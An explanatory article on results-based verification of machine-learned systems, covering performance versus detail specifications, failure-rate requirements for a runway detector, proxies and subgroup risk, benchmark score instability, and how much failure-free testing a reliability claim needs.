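# Results-based verification of safety in machine-learned systems

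## What a results-based requirement is, and why learned systems test it

Results-based verification means judging a system by whether it achieves a stated outcome, while leaving the method to its maker. A hose buyer, for example, can specify in advance the pressure the hose must hold and how it will be tested, then let the manufacturer choose the rubber and reinforcement. Engineers have bought circuit breakers, tractors and tanks this way for decades. Some buyers and regulators now want to do the same with learned systems, such as chatbots and software that detects pedestrians in camera images. A learned system's behaviour depends partly on parameters that a computer has fitted to data, where a programmer would once have written the rules by hand.

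A results-based criterion specifies a required outcome and a check for whether the system has achieved it, but leaves the method open. The verifier, who may be a buyer, a regulator, a certification body or an auditor, uses the check to decide whether the system meets the criterion. A verifier who distrusts the pressure test on a hose can cut the hose open and look. Opening a learned system yields a very long list of numbers, so the verifier has to rely much more on the outcome check.

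### Performance and detail specifications

US military procurement has long put requirements like these in writing. The Defense Standardization Program, which runs the Department of Defense's system of specifications, defines a performance specification as one in which the buyer states the required results and the criteria for verifying them, but not how to achieve them. The buyer also states what the item must do, the environment it must work in and the other equipment it must fit.

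The counterpart of a performance specification is a detail specification, in which the buyer fixes the design, for instance by naming materials or manufacturing steps. This definition comes from MIL-STD-961, the US Department of Defense's standard for writing specifications. The Defense Standardization Program's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* repeats it, along with the rule that a document containing both kinds of requirement still counts as a detail specification.

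The Defense Standardization Program's first *Performance Specification Guide*, of June 1995, advises against writing "All mowers shall be rust-proofed in accordance with MIL-SPEC-xxxx" and recommends "All mowers shall be treated with the manufacturer's commercial standard rust-proofing treatment" instead. The second clause frees the manufacturer from the military process, but it includes no required result and no check, so a mower that rusts in a month could comply. A full results-based criterion would specify how much rust the buyer will tolerate after a stated exposure to salt and water.

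A clause about hose in the same guide comes closer. The old text called for corrosion-resistant steel wire, in one layer of braid for smaller hoses and two for larger ones. The Defense Standardization Program comments that steel braid may not be the best reinforcement, and that the user needs a hose that withstands a specified pressure. The program also points out that when officials rewrote an actual fuel-hose specification, MIL-H-370G, as the performance specification MIL-PRF-370H, it cited hardly fewer documents than the original 18. Dropping references to materials and parts does not always make a specification shorter, because the buyer may need more test-method standards to check the results.

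The program's argument for leaving out the method depends on who knows how to make the product. If the buyer knows, the manufacturer does not, and the buyer explains it clearly, then a clause specifying the method does little harm. If the manufacturer knows, the buyer loses whatever improvement the manufacturer might have offered. The harm becomes serious when the buyer is unsure how to make the product at all. Buyers of learned systems are usually this unsure, and to a large extent their suppliers are too, because they can describe how they trained the system but often cannot explain how it arrives at an answer.

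Even a performance specification may contain some detail. A buyer may require an engine to run on a named fuel, because the fuel is an interface with the rest of the supply system, but cannot require particular materials for the engine itself. A buyer may also prohibit certain materials or processes for safety reasons, according to the Defense Standardization Program. The Medal of Honor still has a full detail specification because every medal must be identical, and so do fighter pilots' anti-g garments, which the program describes as a critical safety item.

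For learned systems, the most important difference between the two approaches is how they handle reliability. The Defense Standardization Program explains that in a performance specification, the buyer sets a numerical reliability requirement, such as a minimum mean time between failures, and defines the conditions in which it must be met. In a detail specification, the buyer often gets reliability by ordering a design already known to be reliable. Buyers mostly can't do this with a learned system, because two suppliers can train the same network design on different data and end up with products that behave differently.

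### What changed in 1994

According to the Defense Standardization Program, the U.S. Department of Defense has favoured performance specifications, wherever practicable, since it set up the program in 1952. Many people instead date the American preference for them to a memorandum that William Perry, then Secretary of Defense, signed on 29 June 1994. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Guide for the Preparation and Use of Performance Specifications* is some independent evidence that the preference is older than the memorandum, since it came out three months earlier, on 15 March 1994.

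Perry added enforcement by requiring managers of major acquisition programmes to get a waiver before they could cite a detailed military specification as a requirement. Until then nobody had labelled specifications as detailed or performance, and most were probably a mixture of the two. The department needed a label to apply the waiver rule, so it created the designation MIL-PRF for performance specifications, and a year later it issued the guide to explain what qualified.

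Between 1994 and 2000, officials reviewed more than 29,000 specifications and standards, cancelling 6,100 and replacing another 3,500, about a third of the total. The department dropped the waiver rule on 29 March 2005 because it had decided that the practice was established. It kept thousands of detail specifications in use, as the Defense Standardization Program emphasizes. The largest experiment with results-based buying therefore ended in a strong preference for results-based requirements, with exceptions where the buyer had a reason to specify the design.

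### Rules about the design, the result and the developer

The Defense Standardization Program says that the department's main initial concern was with manufacturing and management standards, which constrained how contractors worked, rather than with product specifications. The contrast between performance and detail tends to hide rules about how contractors work, so it helps to separate three things that a buyer or regulator can specify.

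A rule for a hose can specify its design, such as two layers of steel braid, or a result, such as a pressure the hose must hold. It can also specify how the developer works, for example by requiring the hose maker to hold design reviews, keep records and let an auditor read them. Such records are process evidence, which shows how someone developed a system rather than what the system does.

Breaking each of these rules means something different. If the braid is wrong, the hose is not what the buyer ordered, though it may work perfectly well. If the hose bursts below its rated pressure, it has failed to do the one thing the user wanted. If the design reviews never took place, the hose may still be sound, but the buyer has one less reason to believe it.

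The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to show that a learned system meets its requirements and to account for the work that led to that result. It has built its guidance for these systems around "learning assurance". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American practice by three aerospace industry engineers (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), quotes the full definition. Learning assurance consists of planned and systematic actions by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the system meets its requirements at a specified level of performance.

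### Four ways to check a requirement

Engineers sort the checks themselves into four standard methods, with one-line examples that mostly come from the first SD-15 guide:

- Inspection: an examiner looks over an optical detector and finds no dust, fingerprints or moisture on it.
- Analysis: an engineer calculates from a stress model that a hose will hold its rated pressure.
- Demonstration: a driver takes a tank around the Aberdeen Proving Ground terrain course at speeds up to 30 miles per hour.
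- Test: a technician measures the leakage through a closed valve and compares it with a limit of 10 cubic centimetres an hour for each inch of pipe size.

Demonstration and test differ in degree. DASA's *Aerial Delivery Verification Methods*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, treats a demonstration as a basic confirmation that the system can do what is required, without the detailed data-gathering of a test. The vocabulary also varies between documents. In the American standard, "examination" means the hands-on look and "inspection" covers all four methods, while some engineers use "test" for every method. GlobalSpec's *System Verification* attributes confusion between organisations to this inconsistency.

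Buyers who leave the method open should expect to do more checking. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's table *Comparison of Performance and Detail Specification Content* notes that a performance specification often creates a greater need to inspect the first unit off the production line, because the supplier is more likely to have tried something new. Learned systems are an extreme case, since every newly trained model is in a sense a first unit.

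### How a model gets its behaviour

A learned system contains a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function reproduce a set of examples.

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the procedure. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how much fuel an aircraft burns from the hours it flies, and has two past flights to learn from: one hour, 2.0 tonnes; two hours, 4.2 tonnes. She chooses the function

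fuel = θ × hours

and leaves θ open. To compare candidate values she needs a measure of error, which the field calls a loss function. The usual choice for a problem like this is the sum of the squared differences between prediction and record:

L(θ) = (1·θ − 2.0)² + (2·θ − 4.2)²

With θ = 1, the model predicts 1 and 2 tonnes, and the loss is 5.84. The loss is smallest at θ = 2.08, where it is 0.008, so training returns that value. Nobody typed it into the program. If the second record had been 5.0 tonnes, the same program would have returned 2.4.

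Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) say in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, as instructions determine the behaviour of an ordinary one. Their paper comes from a working group of aerospace, rail and car engineers who wanted to identify the obstacles to certification. The group considered only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. Excluding models that keep learning makes verification easier, because a check on such a model applies only to the version checked.

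Delseny and colleagues also explain why the trained function will not quite match the one the engineer wanted. Approximation error arises because a straight line through zero cannot represent the extra fuel an aircraft burns at take-off, whatever θ she chooses. Estimation error, or generalisation error, arises because the two flights are only a sample, and two others would have given a different θ. In a large model there may also be optimisation error, because the search can settle on parameter values that are better than nearby ones but not the best. The engineer is training a model because she does not know the function she wants, so she cannot calculate how far the model is from it. She can only test the model on further examples and count the mistakes.

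In the fuel model, θ still stands for something, namely tonnes per hour. The neural networks that handle images and language use the same kind of fitting but have very many parameters, often called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the results on. A single weight in the middle of such a network does not stand for anything an engineer could name.

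### Tracing and coverage

Conventional software assurance depends on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. For example, if a warning must sound below 500 feet, a line in the program compares the altitude with 500. A reviewer can find that line, check that it is right, and ask which requirement every other line serves. Aviation software standards assume that developers can do this.

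A network that has learned from recorded flights when to sound the warning has no line of code that corresponds to the warning requirement. Its behaviour comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights take part in everything else the network does. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that engineers can link requirements directly to weights only to a limited extent. They say the problem starts with the requirements themselves, because the intended behaviour emerges from the training data and nobody need have written it down as a series of "shall" statements.

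Code coverage, another standard tool, fails in a more surprising way. Coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has run. The altitude program has two branches, one for altitudes below 500 feet and one for all others. A test at 1,000 feet runs only one of them, so branch coverage is 50 per cent, and the tester can see that a low altitude needs testing too. Low coverage can also reveal code that isn't needed to meet any requirement.

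The program that runs a neural network is, with few exceptions, a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, all of which the computer performs for every input. A single test case can therefore give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. One photograph of an empty runway would be enough, but it would not show the tester how the network responds to a runway with a truck on it. The network distinguishes the two scenes through the values of its weights, which coverage tools do not measure.

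Regulators have so far responded by collecting several kinds of evidence at once. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the supplier Collins Aerospace sought approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design, its training data and its training procedure, and supplied test results showing that it met its requirements. Collins and the agency agreed on a way to show compliance, but they had deliberately picked an easy case, in which the network only advises and a pilot always decides.

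### Two obstacles to looking inside

People often call a learned system a "black box", a phrase that can refer to two different obstacles. One is that nobody can interpret the parameters. Even with every weight and the supplier's full cooperation, the verifier may be unable to tell why the system braked or failed to. The other is that the supplier will not disclose the parameters, perhaps to protect a trade secret. The verifier then has black-box access, which means it can only submit inputs and see outputs.

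Either obstacle can occur without the other. Delseny and colleagues list simple linear models as easy to interpret, so a supplier who hides one behind an online service is withholding something an expert could read. A neural network can be hard to interpret even when its developer has published all its weights. A contract clause, a statute or a trusted third party can overcome a refusal to disclose, but no contract can make a supplier hand over an explanation it does not have.

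Disclosing the weights is still useful when nobody can interpret them. Inspection is the most limited of the four methods in this case, since there is little to see. Analysis remains partly possible, because a mathematician with access to the weights can sometimes prove a property of a function without understanding how it came about. She usually can't do this without the weights. A verifier with black-box access can only use demonstration and testing, and has to rely on the supplier's claims for the rest.

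A buyer or regulator can hold a learned system to results alone only if someone can specify the result and a verifier can establish from outside that the system achieves it. These two conditions match the two halves of a performance specification.

The first is difficult because developers use machine learning for tasks that are hard to program in the ordinary way, such as recognising objects in images. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A buyer can instead write the requirement in terms of streets and people, but must then decide which people, in what light, at what distance, and how many misses are too many.

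The second is hard because a verifier can extrapolate less from tests of a learned system than from tests of a hose. A hose that holds 300 pounds per square inch will also hold 200, so a tester who knows some physics can skip the lower pressure. A network that recognises a thousand pedestrians may miss the next one because of a small change in the image, and the tester has no physical law for predicting which change that will be.

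## Stating a required result that can be checked

Xwing, a San Francisco company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, trained a neural network to find the runway in camera images during landing. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains how a developer might argue for the network's certification. They require that the network fail to detect the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. They call the hazard analysis behind this number "notional", meaning that it illustrates the method, but they trained a real network on images that came mostly from real flights.

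A verifier couldn't check "once in 10,000 approaches" as it stands, because it doesn't specify which approaches count or how sure the verifier must be. A checkable requirement has six parts:

| Part | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| The failure that counts | For a full second during an approach, the detector reports no runway or outlines the wrong area |
| Operational design domain | Clear daylight; standard markings; one runway in the approach path, fully visible; 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from touchdown |
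| Distribution of conditions | Distances, angles and airports in the proportions found in the operator's flight records |
| Permitted failure rate | 1 in 10,000 approaches |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |
| Decision rule | Accept only if the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is no higher than the permitted rate |

The operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, mostly follows the one Cappi, Cohen and colleagues wrote for a similar detector in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024). The restriction to clear daylight comes from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). The one-second rule, the 95 per cent figure and the decision rule are illustrative, since Durand, Dubois and Moss only compare a single estimate with the limit.

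### Where the 1 in 10,000 comes from

Engineers derive a limit like this from the harm a failure would do to the aircraft. In a functional hazard analysis, they list what the aircraft must do, how each function can fail and how bad each failure would be. Worse failures have to be rarer. Durand and colleagues class a loss of heading as catastrophic and allow it once in a billion approaches. They class a wrong position as hazardous and allow it once in 10 million, and they class an undetected runway as major and allow it once in 10,000.

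The engineers then draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of component failures that would cause each hazard. Durand and colleagues give the result of this step without the arithmetic, but a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the aircraft loses its position only if the detector misses the runway and an independent radio guidance system also fails, which happens once in 1,000 approaches. If the aircraft may lose its position once in 10 million approaches, then

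P(detector misses) × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000

and the detector may miss once in 10,000. Without the radio system, the detector would have to meet the limit of 1 in 10 million by itself. Independence matters just as much. If a shared power fault meant that the radio also failed in a tenth of the approaches where the detector missed, the aircraft would lose its position once in 100,000 approaches, a hundred times too often. The limit therefore applies to a detector in a particular aircraft, and an engineer who moves the same network to another aircraft has to calculate it again.

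The unit matters too. The aviation standard that Durand and colleagues reproduce sets its severity bands per flight hour, while their limits are per approach. Xwing's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 approaches would allow about two missed runways a year, assuming one approach per flight.

Somebody has to decide that two a year is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare this decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They argue that a public authority should decide openly, before anyone tests the system, because the decision cannot be made on engineering grounds alone.

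### What happens when a part is missing

If a requirement doesn't define failure, the definition a verifier chooses can decide whether the system passes. If the camera takes 500 images during an approach and the detector misses 1 image in 10,000 at random, about 5 per cent of approaches will include at least one miss. Xwing's design has a tracker that follows the runway from image to image, so a single miss may do no harm, but a hundred in a row might. If the verifier counts only missing reports as failures, a detector that reports a runway in every image will never fail. Cappi and colleagues require the detector's box to contain the whole runway with a margin of x pixels on each side. They don't specify x, so the verifier has to choose it.

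A developer can sometimes meet a required limit by narrowing the domain. Durand and colleagues estimated that their detector failed 5.8 times in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. They had stopped the analysis early to show what a developer might do after a bad result. One option was to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which was enough to meet the limit without any change to the network. This may be a sensible fix, but something else must then guide the aircraft until it gets that close. Cappi and colleagues say that a developer who narrows the domain must negotiate the change with the designers of the whole system.

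Even with a fixed domain, the failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a runway detector in a flight simulator at 999 combinations of distance and glide angle. The detector failed at 571 of them (57 per cent). Because their search method targets failures, they weighted each result by how likely an aircraft was to encounter that combination in flight. The estimated failure rate dropped to 5.8 in 1,000.

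The weights were assumptions. Moss and colleagues assumed that distances cluster near the runway, with about 4.5 per cent of them beyond 2 nautical miles. Under the wider spread that Durand and colleagues assumed, the share is about 18 per cent, so the estimated failure rate of a detector that failed only at long range would be about four times as high. Moss and colleagues warn that their estimate depends largely on the choice of distribution and recommend learning it from flight data. Curiously, both papers report 5.8 in 1,000, even though they assumed different spreads and Durand and colleagues ran a tenth as many rounds of the search. The figure is better evidence of how the method works than of how safe the detector is.

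Requiring a confidence level makes it less likely that an unsafe system will pass by luck. Durand and colleagues kept back a certification set of 3,488 images from nine flights, which the developers had never seen. A detector that misses the runway on one approach in ten would still get through nine approaches without a miss 39 per cent of the time. Showing with high confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of approaches.

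The decision rule determines whether remaining doubt counts for or against the supplier. If a detector misses once in 20,000 test approaches, the observed rate is half the limit, and a verifier who looks only at that rate will accept the detector. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 1 in 4,200, which is above the limit, so a verifier who requires the supplier to prove the claim will reject it. The rule should also cover resubmission, because a supplier with unlimited attempts will eventually pass by chance. Durand and colleagues would let developers learn the general features of failed cases but not train on the cases themselves.

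### The incomplete-specification argument

The main objection to all this is that the people who most need a results-based criterion are the least able to write one. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can fully specify.
2. A results-based criterion needs a specification of the result.
3. A results-based criterion for a learned system therefore covers only part of what matters.

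Salay and Czarnecki (2018) defend the first premise in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a study of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software. They cite evidence that rules only partly capture a category such as "pedestrian" and that people also need examples. A set of training images cannot replace a specification, because the set is finite, while a specification covers every image the camera might take. Salay and Czarnecki calculated that without a specification, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can interpret the model.

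The second premise is less secure, because "specification" can mean either the rule a programmer needs, which gives the right answer for every possible image, or what a verifier needs, which is only some way to judge the answers the system gave during the trial. People who could never write a rule for finding runways can still mark a runway's edges in a photograph, and Xwing hired people to do this. So a verifier can sometimes score a system's results even when the developer used machine learning because the rule was too hard to write.

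Part of the conclusion still holds, because a verifier can only score the failures that someone thought to include. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes three "overarching properties" that the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced as an alternative to its usual software standard: intent (the specified behaviour is what people actually want), correctness (the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions) and acceptability (anything else in the system is safe). Passing a test is evidence of correctness. But if the criterion leaves out something important, the system lacks intent, and more trials against the same criterion will not reveal the omission.

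Defenders of results-based criteria reply that engineers can specify safety properties the system must have without specifying the whole task. Salay and Czarnecki call such properties partial specifications. One kind is a necessary condition, which everything the system labels a pedestrian must satisfy, such as being less than 8 feet tall. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) proposes a similar height limit, of 9 feet, for filtering out false detections. Another kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the answer alone. If F is the classifier, I is an image and g moves the contents of the image one pixel to the right, the requirement is

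F(g(I)) = F(I)

for every image. Nobody has to define a pedestrian to check that.

Some partial specifications rely on terms that are as hard to define as the thing being specified. One example is the rule that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. The rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also requires a computer to recognise legs and arms, which are no easier to define than pedestrians, a difficulty that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

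The reply works much better when engineers can replace the task with a stricter but simpler one. To avoid a collision, a car only has to detect that something is ahead, not identify it as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a conventional program could detect all objects and handle the safety-critical part, while a network classifies them. The stricter requirement must still allow a useful product, since few people would buy a car that stopped for every plastic bag, even if it never hit a pedestrian.

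### Three tests of the reply

For runway detection, the reply largely holds. Airports paint runways with standardised markings, experts rarely disagree about where a runway is, and the domain excludes difficult cases such as partly hidden runways. Other components also check some of what the criterion leaves out. In Xwing's design, a health monitor checks whether the detector has found the expected runway and whether the detected corners are geometrically plausible.

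"As safe as a careful human driver" is harder to check, because a regulator first needs a model of what a careful driver would have done. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the usual standard, which is that an automated vehicle must avoid every collision that a careful and competent driver could avoid in the same scenario. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping takes this approach. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes its requirement that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and explains that the regulation uses simulated drivers to set benchmarks in three types of scenario.

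A careful driver must avoid preventable collisions, and engineers can test whether a vehicle does so without fully defining good driving. But three types of scenario cover only a small part of driving. A vehicle could pass all of them and still block an ambulance, or stop so often that other drivers take risks to overtake it. The reply holds here for the listed collisions, and someone has to keep extending the list.

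If the required result is "does not give harmful advice", verifiers may be unable to score the trials reliably, because the same advice can be safe for one person and harmful to another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports an exploratory study of answers about health and finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety, but for highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same answers fell to 3 when evaluators knew the user's circumstances. Adding details to the prompts did not close the gap, whether they were details that users said they would disclose or details that professionals considered relevant.

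A verifier can still specify some requirements for harmless advice, such as not explaining how to build a bomb. But a chatbot could meet all of them and still give ruinous advice to someone in debt. To cover that failure, the criterion would have to describe the users as well as the answers, and a verifier who reads only the transcripts would not have enough information to apply it.

### Outcomes and proxies

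When the outcome is hard to observe, a verifier may measure something easier that is expected to correlate with it. Durand and colleagues report that their detector scored 0.89 for its boxes and 0.99 for its runway corners on a standard measure of precision that runs from 0 to 1. Despite these high scores, the detector missed its safety limit by a factor of 58. The limit concerns how often the aircraft is left without a detected runway, while the scores reflect how closely the outlines match the labels across a set of images.

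A proxy can also have no stated link to harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its risk score is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.25. The example doesn't specify what event, if any, occurs 18 per cent of the time, so nobody could use the score to predict how many people the system will hurt.

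Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, recommend tests that correspond to something in the system's working environment. For a self-driving car, they consider testing against changes in the weather more meaningful than testing against changes in image contrast. Contrast is easier to adjust on a computer, but a buyer would have to know how much contrast is lost in fog to interpret the result.

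People may also come to treat a proxy as the outcome itself. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how researchers measure toxic language with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark (a standard set of test items). An automated service, Perspective API, scores the outputs. This score has become the accepted standard for toxicity despite known biases, and the service is due to close.

### Absolute and comparative limits

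"At most 1 in 10,000 approaches" is an absolute limit. British nuclear regulation also sets absolute limits, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, regardless of how dangerous other plants are.

A comparative limit requires the system to be at least as good as something else, such as a human driver or the previous version. This is useful when people cannot agree on an absolute limit. The usual statistical check is a non-inferiority test, which the new system passes if the data rule out its being worse than the comparator by more than an agreed margin. Increases in risk within the margin can compound when each version is compared only with the last. If each version may be 10 per cent riskier than its predecessor, the tenth update may be 2.6 times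 as risky as the original, even though every update passed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that this kind of comparison is common among developers of the most capable AI models. Many assess "marginal risk", the difference between a system's risk and a chosen baseline, while older safety-critical industries use a stable baseline. A developer that includes competitors' models in its baseline could find little marginal risk in a dangerous product only because similar products are already on sale.

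### Averages and subgroups

An average can satisfy a limit while one group of users bears far more than the permitted risk. Suppose a runway detector has the following long-run record, and the limit is 1 miss in 10,000 approaches:

| Runway markings | Approaches | Misses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 98,000 | 4 | 1 in 24,500 |
| Worn | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 500 |
| All | 100,000 | 8 | 1 in 12,500 |

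The detector's average failure rate is within the limit, but its rate at airports with worn markings is 20 times the limit. A pilot who flies only to those airports faces the higher rate on every approach.

Levy and Perl propose a "risk budget" that would allow this. They add up the failure probability in each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs:

P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | condition i) ≤ δ

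Here ωᵢ is the share of use in condition i, and δ is the permitted rate. For the runway detector, the sum is 0.98 × 4/98,000 + 0.02 × 4/2,000, or 8 in 100,000, which is below the limit. Levy and Perl apply the formula to a car's camera, with conditions such as glare and a scratched lens. Averaging over these conditions is reasonable if every car meets them about equally often. It is much less reasonable if the conditions are people's skin colour or wheelchair use, because the same people then face the extra risk every time. Levy and Perl state that their framework does not address fairness.

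A subgroup limit requires P(failure | condition i) to stay below a stated rate for every i. It takes more testing to check, since only 2 approaches in 100 provide evidence about worn markings. It also protects only the groups that someone has named, so a verifier who didn't think to separate worn markings from fresh ones would see only the bottom row of the table.

### Recent work on measurable thresholds

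Levy and Perl observe that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without putting a number on it. They propose that a public authority first set the permitted failure probability and the range of inputs, and that a statistical test then determine whether the system passes. The test makes many slightly altered copies of an image, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy, and fits a bell curve to those values to estimate how often an error would occur. It repeats this for many images and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate.

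The method's estimates came within 1 per cent of the true values on networks small enough for an exact count. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve often fits badly when the inputs are sentences with typing errors. They also describe their main example, an emergency braking system, as a proof of concept. The example defines failure too narrowly, because the test starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly and so leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in the original image. The units do not match either, since the permitted rate is one failure in a billion hours, while the test estimates errors per altered image.

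Other researchers want the same precision from developers of general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for developers who express the risk they will tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes what it would take to turn verbal thresholds for cyberattacks into measurable probabilities connected to harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can perform certain tasks. A capability threshold is a proxy too, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face.

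### Benchmark scores as grounds for approval

In practice, regulators may rely on benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) predicts that benchmarks will play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system could win approval by scoring well on a test that no longer separates good models from bad ones, or whose questions had leaked into the system's training data.

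In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested how stable safety benchmark scores are. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on laws and company policies, and wrote each in 20 formats that changed details such as capital letters and punctuation but kept the meaning. They gave all of these to 11 language models and used another model to judge whether each answer was a proper refusal. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between formats, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20. A model close to a regulator's pass mark could therefore pass or fail depending on how the requests were formatted.

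Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems", and propose mandatory human oversight for high-risk uses instead. Levy and Perl overstate the experiment by citing it as proof about leading language models. The models tested had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and were not the strongest available, and the automated judge may have added some of the variation. The result still shows that a single score from a single format is a poor basis for approval.

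A defender of benchmarks could answer that the test had only left out the distribution of conditions. If users type in many formats, the verifier should sample many formats and set a limit for the worst of them. Stanovsky and colleagues' deeper objection is that nobody knows which variables affect a language model's answers, so nobody can list the conditions to sample. Engineers testing a runway detector can start with distance, angle and light because they know how a camera forms an image, but they have no comparable theory of language models that would have told them to vary the capital letters in a prompt.

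## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Suppose a verifier tests the runway detector on n approaches and the detector never misses. A poor detector can also pass a short test by luck, so n must be large enough to make that unlikely.

If the detector's true failure rate is p, it gets through one approach with probability 1 − p, and through n independent approaches with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a detector with an unacceptable p should have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

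(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is very close to −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact number for the runway detector's limit of 1 in 10,000 is 29,956 approaches. The other limits in Durand and colleagues' hazard analysis require far more. The last column of the table assumes 400 approaches a week, the rate at Xwing's airline.

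| Permitted failure rate | Approaches without a failure | Time at 400 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 140,000 years |

A verifier who wants 99 per cent confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with matching figures from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. To support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the table requires 30,000 failure-free uses at 95 per cent confidence, or 46,000 at 99 per cent.

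A supplier whose detector meets the limit can easily fail this test. A detector that misses once in 20,000 approaches has half the miss rate the limit allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a miss. To have a 95 per cent chance, a detector would need a miss rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A test plan that allows a few misses is fairer to suppliers of good detectors but requires more approaches.

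### What the rule assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match those in service, the system stays the same throughout, and someone can reliably tell when it has failed.

Independent trials are easy to overcount. Durand and colleagues' certification set has 3,488 images, but they come from nine flights. Images from the same approach share a runway, weather and light, so a detector that cannot cope with one of those conditions will probably fail on hundreds of images together. Nine approaches without a failure exclude only failure rates above 28 per cent per approach. Treating every image as an independent trial would wrongly suggest that the test excludes failure rates above about 1 in 1,200 per image.

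Even a long test can miss a condition that matters. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, on which software from Ariane 4 met slightly different flight conditions and failed catastrophically.

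After a system is changed, testing has to start over unless the developer can justify carrying the old evidence over. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that each run for 10,000 hours. One never fails, while the other fails ten times and engineers fix the defect each time. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to show new ones in the next 10,000 hours. The problem is worse for a learned system, because retraining a network to handle worn runway markings could also change how it handles fresh ones.

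If whoever judges the outputs overlooks half of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean approaches support a limit of only 1 in 5,000.

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because they think it is usually wrong to assume that a program has the same probability of failing on every run. A program that counts its runs in a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Defenders of the statistics reply that a program always responds the same way to exactly the same circumstances, but nobody knows when those circumstances will arise.

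This reply works well for a network with fixed weights that carries nothing over from one image to the next, but less well for the tracker that follows the runway across images. If the failure rate changes over time, the verifier needs more testing than the rule gives, so 3/p is best treated as a minimum.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this requirement is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from only one of the many critical systems on board.

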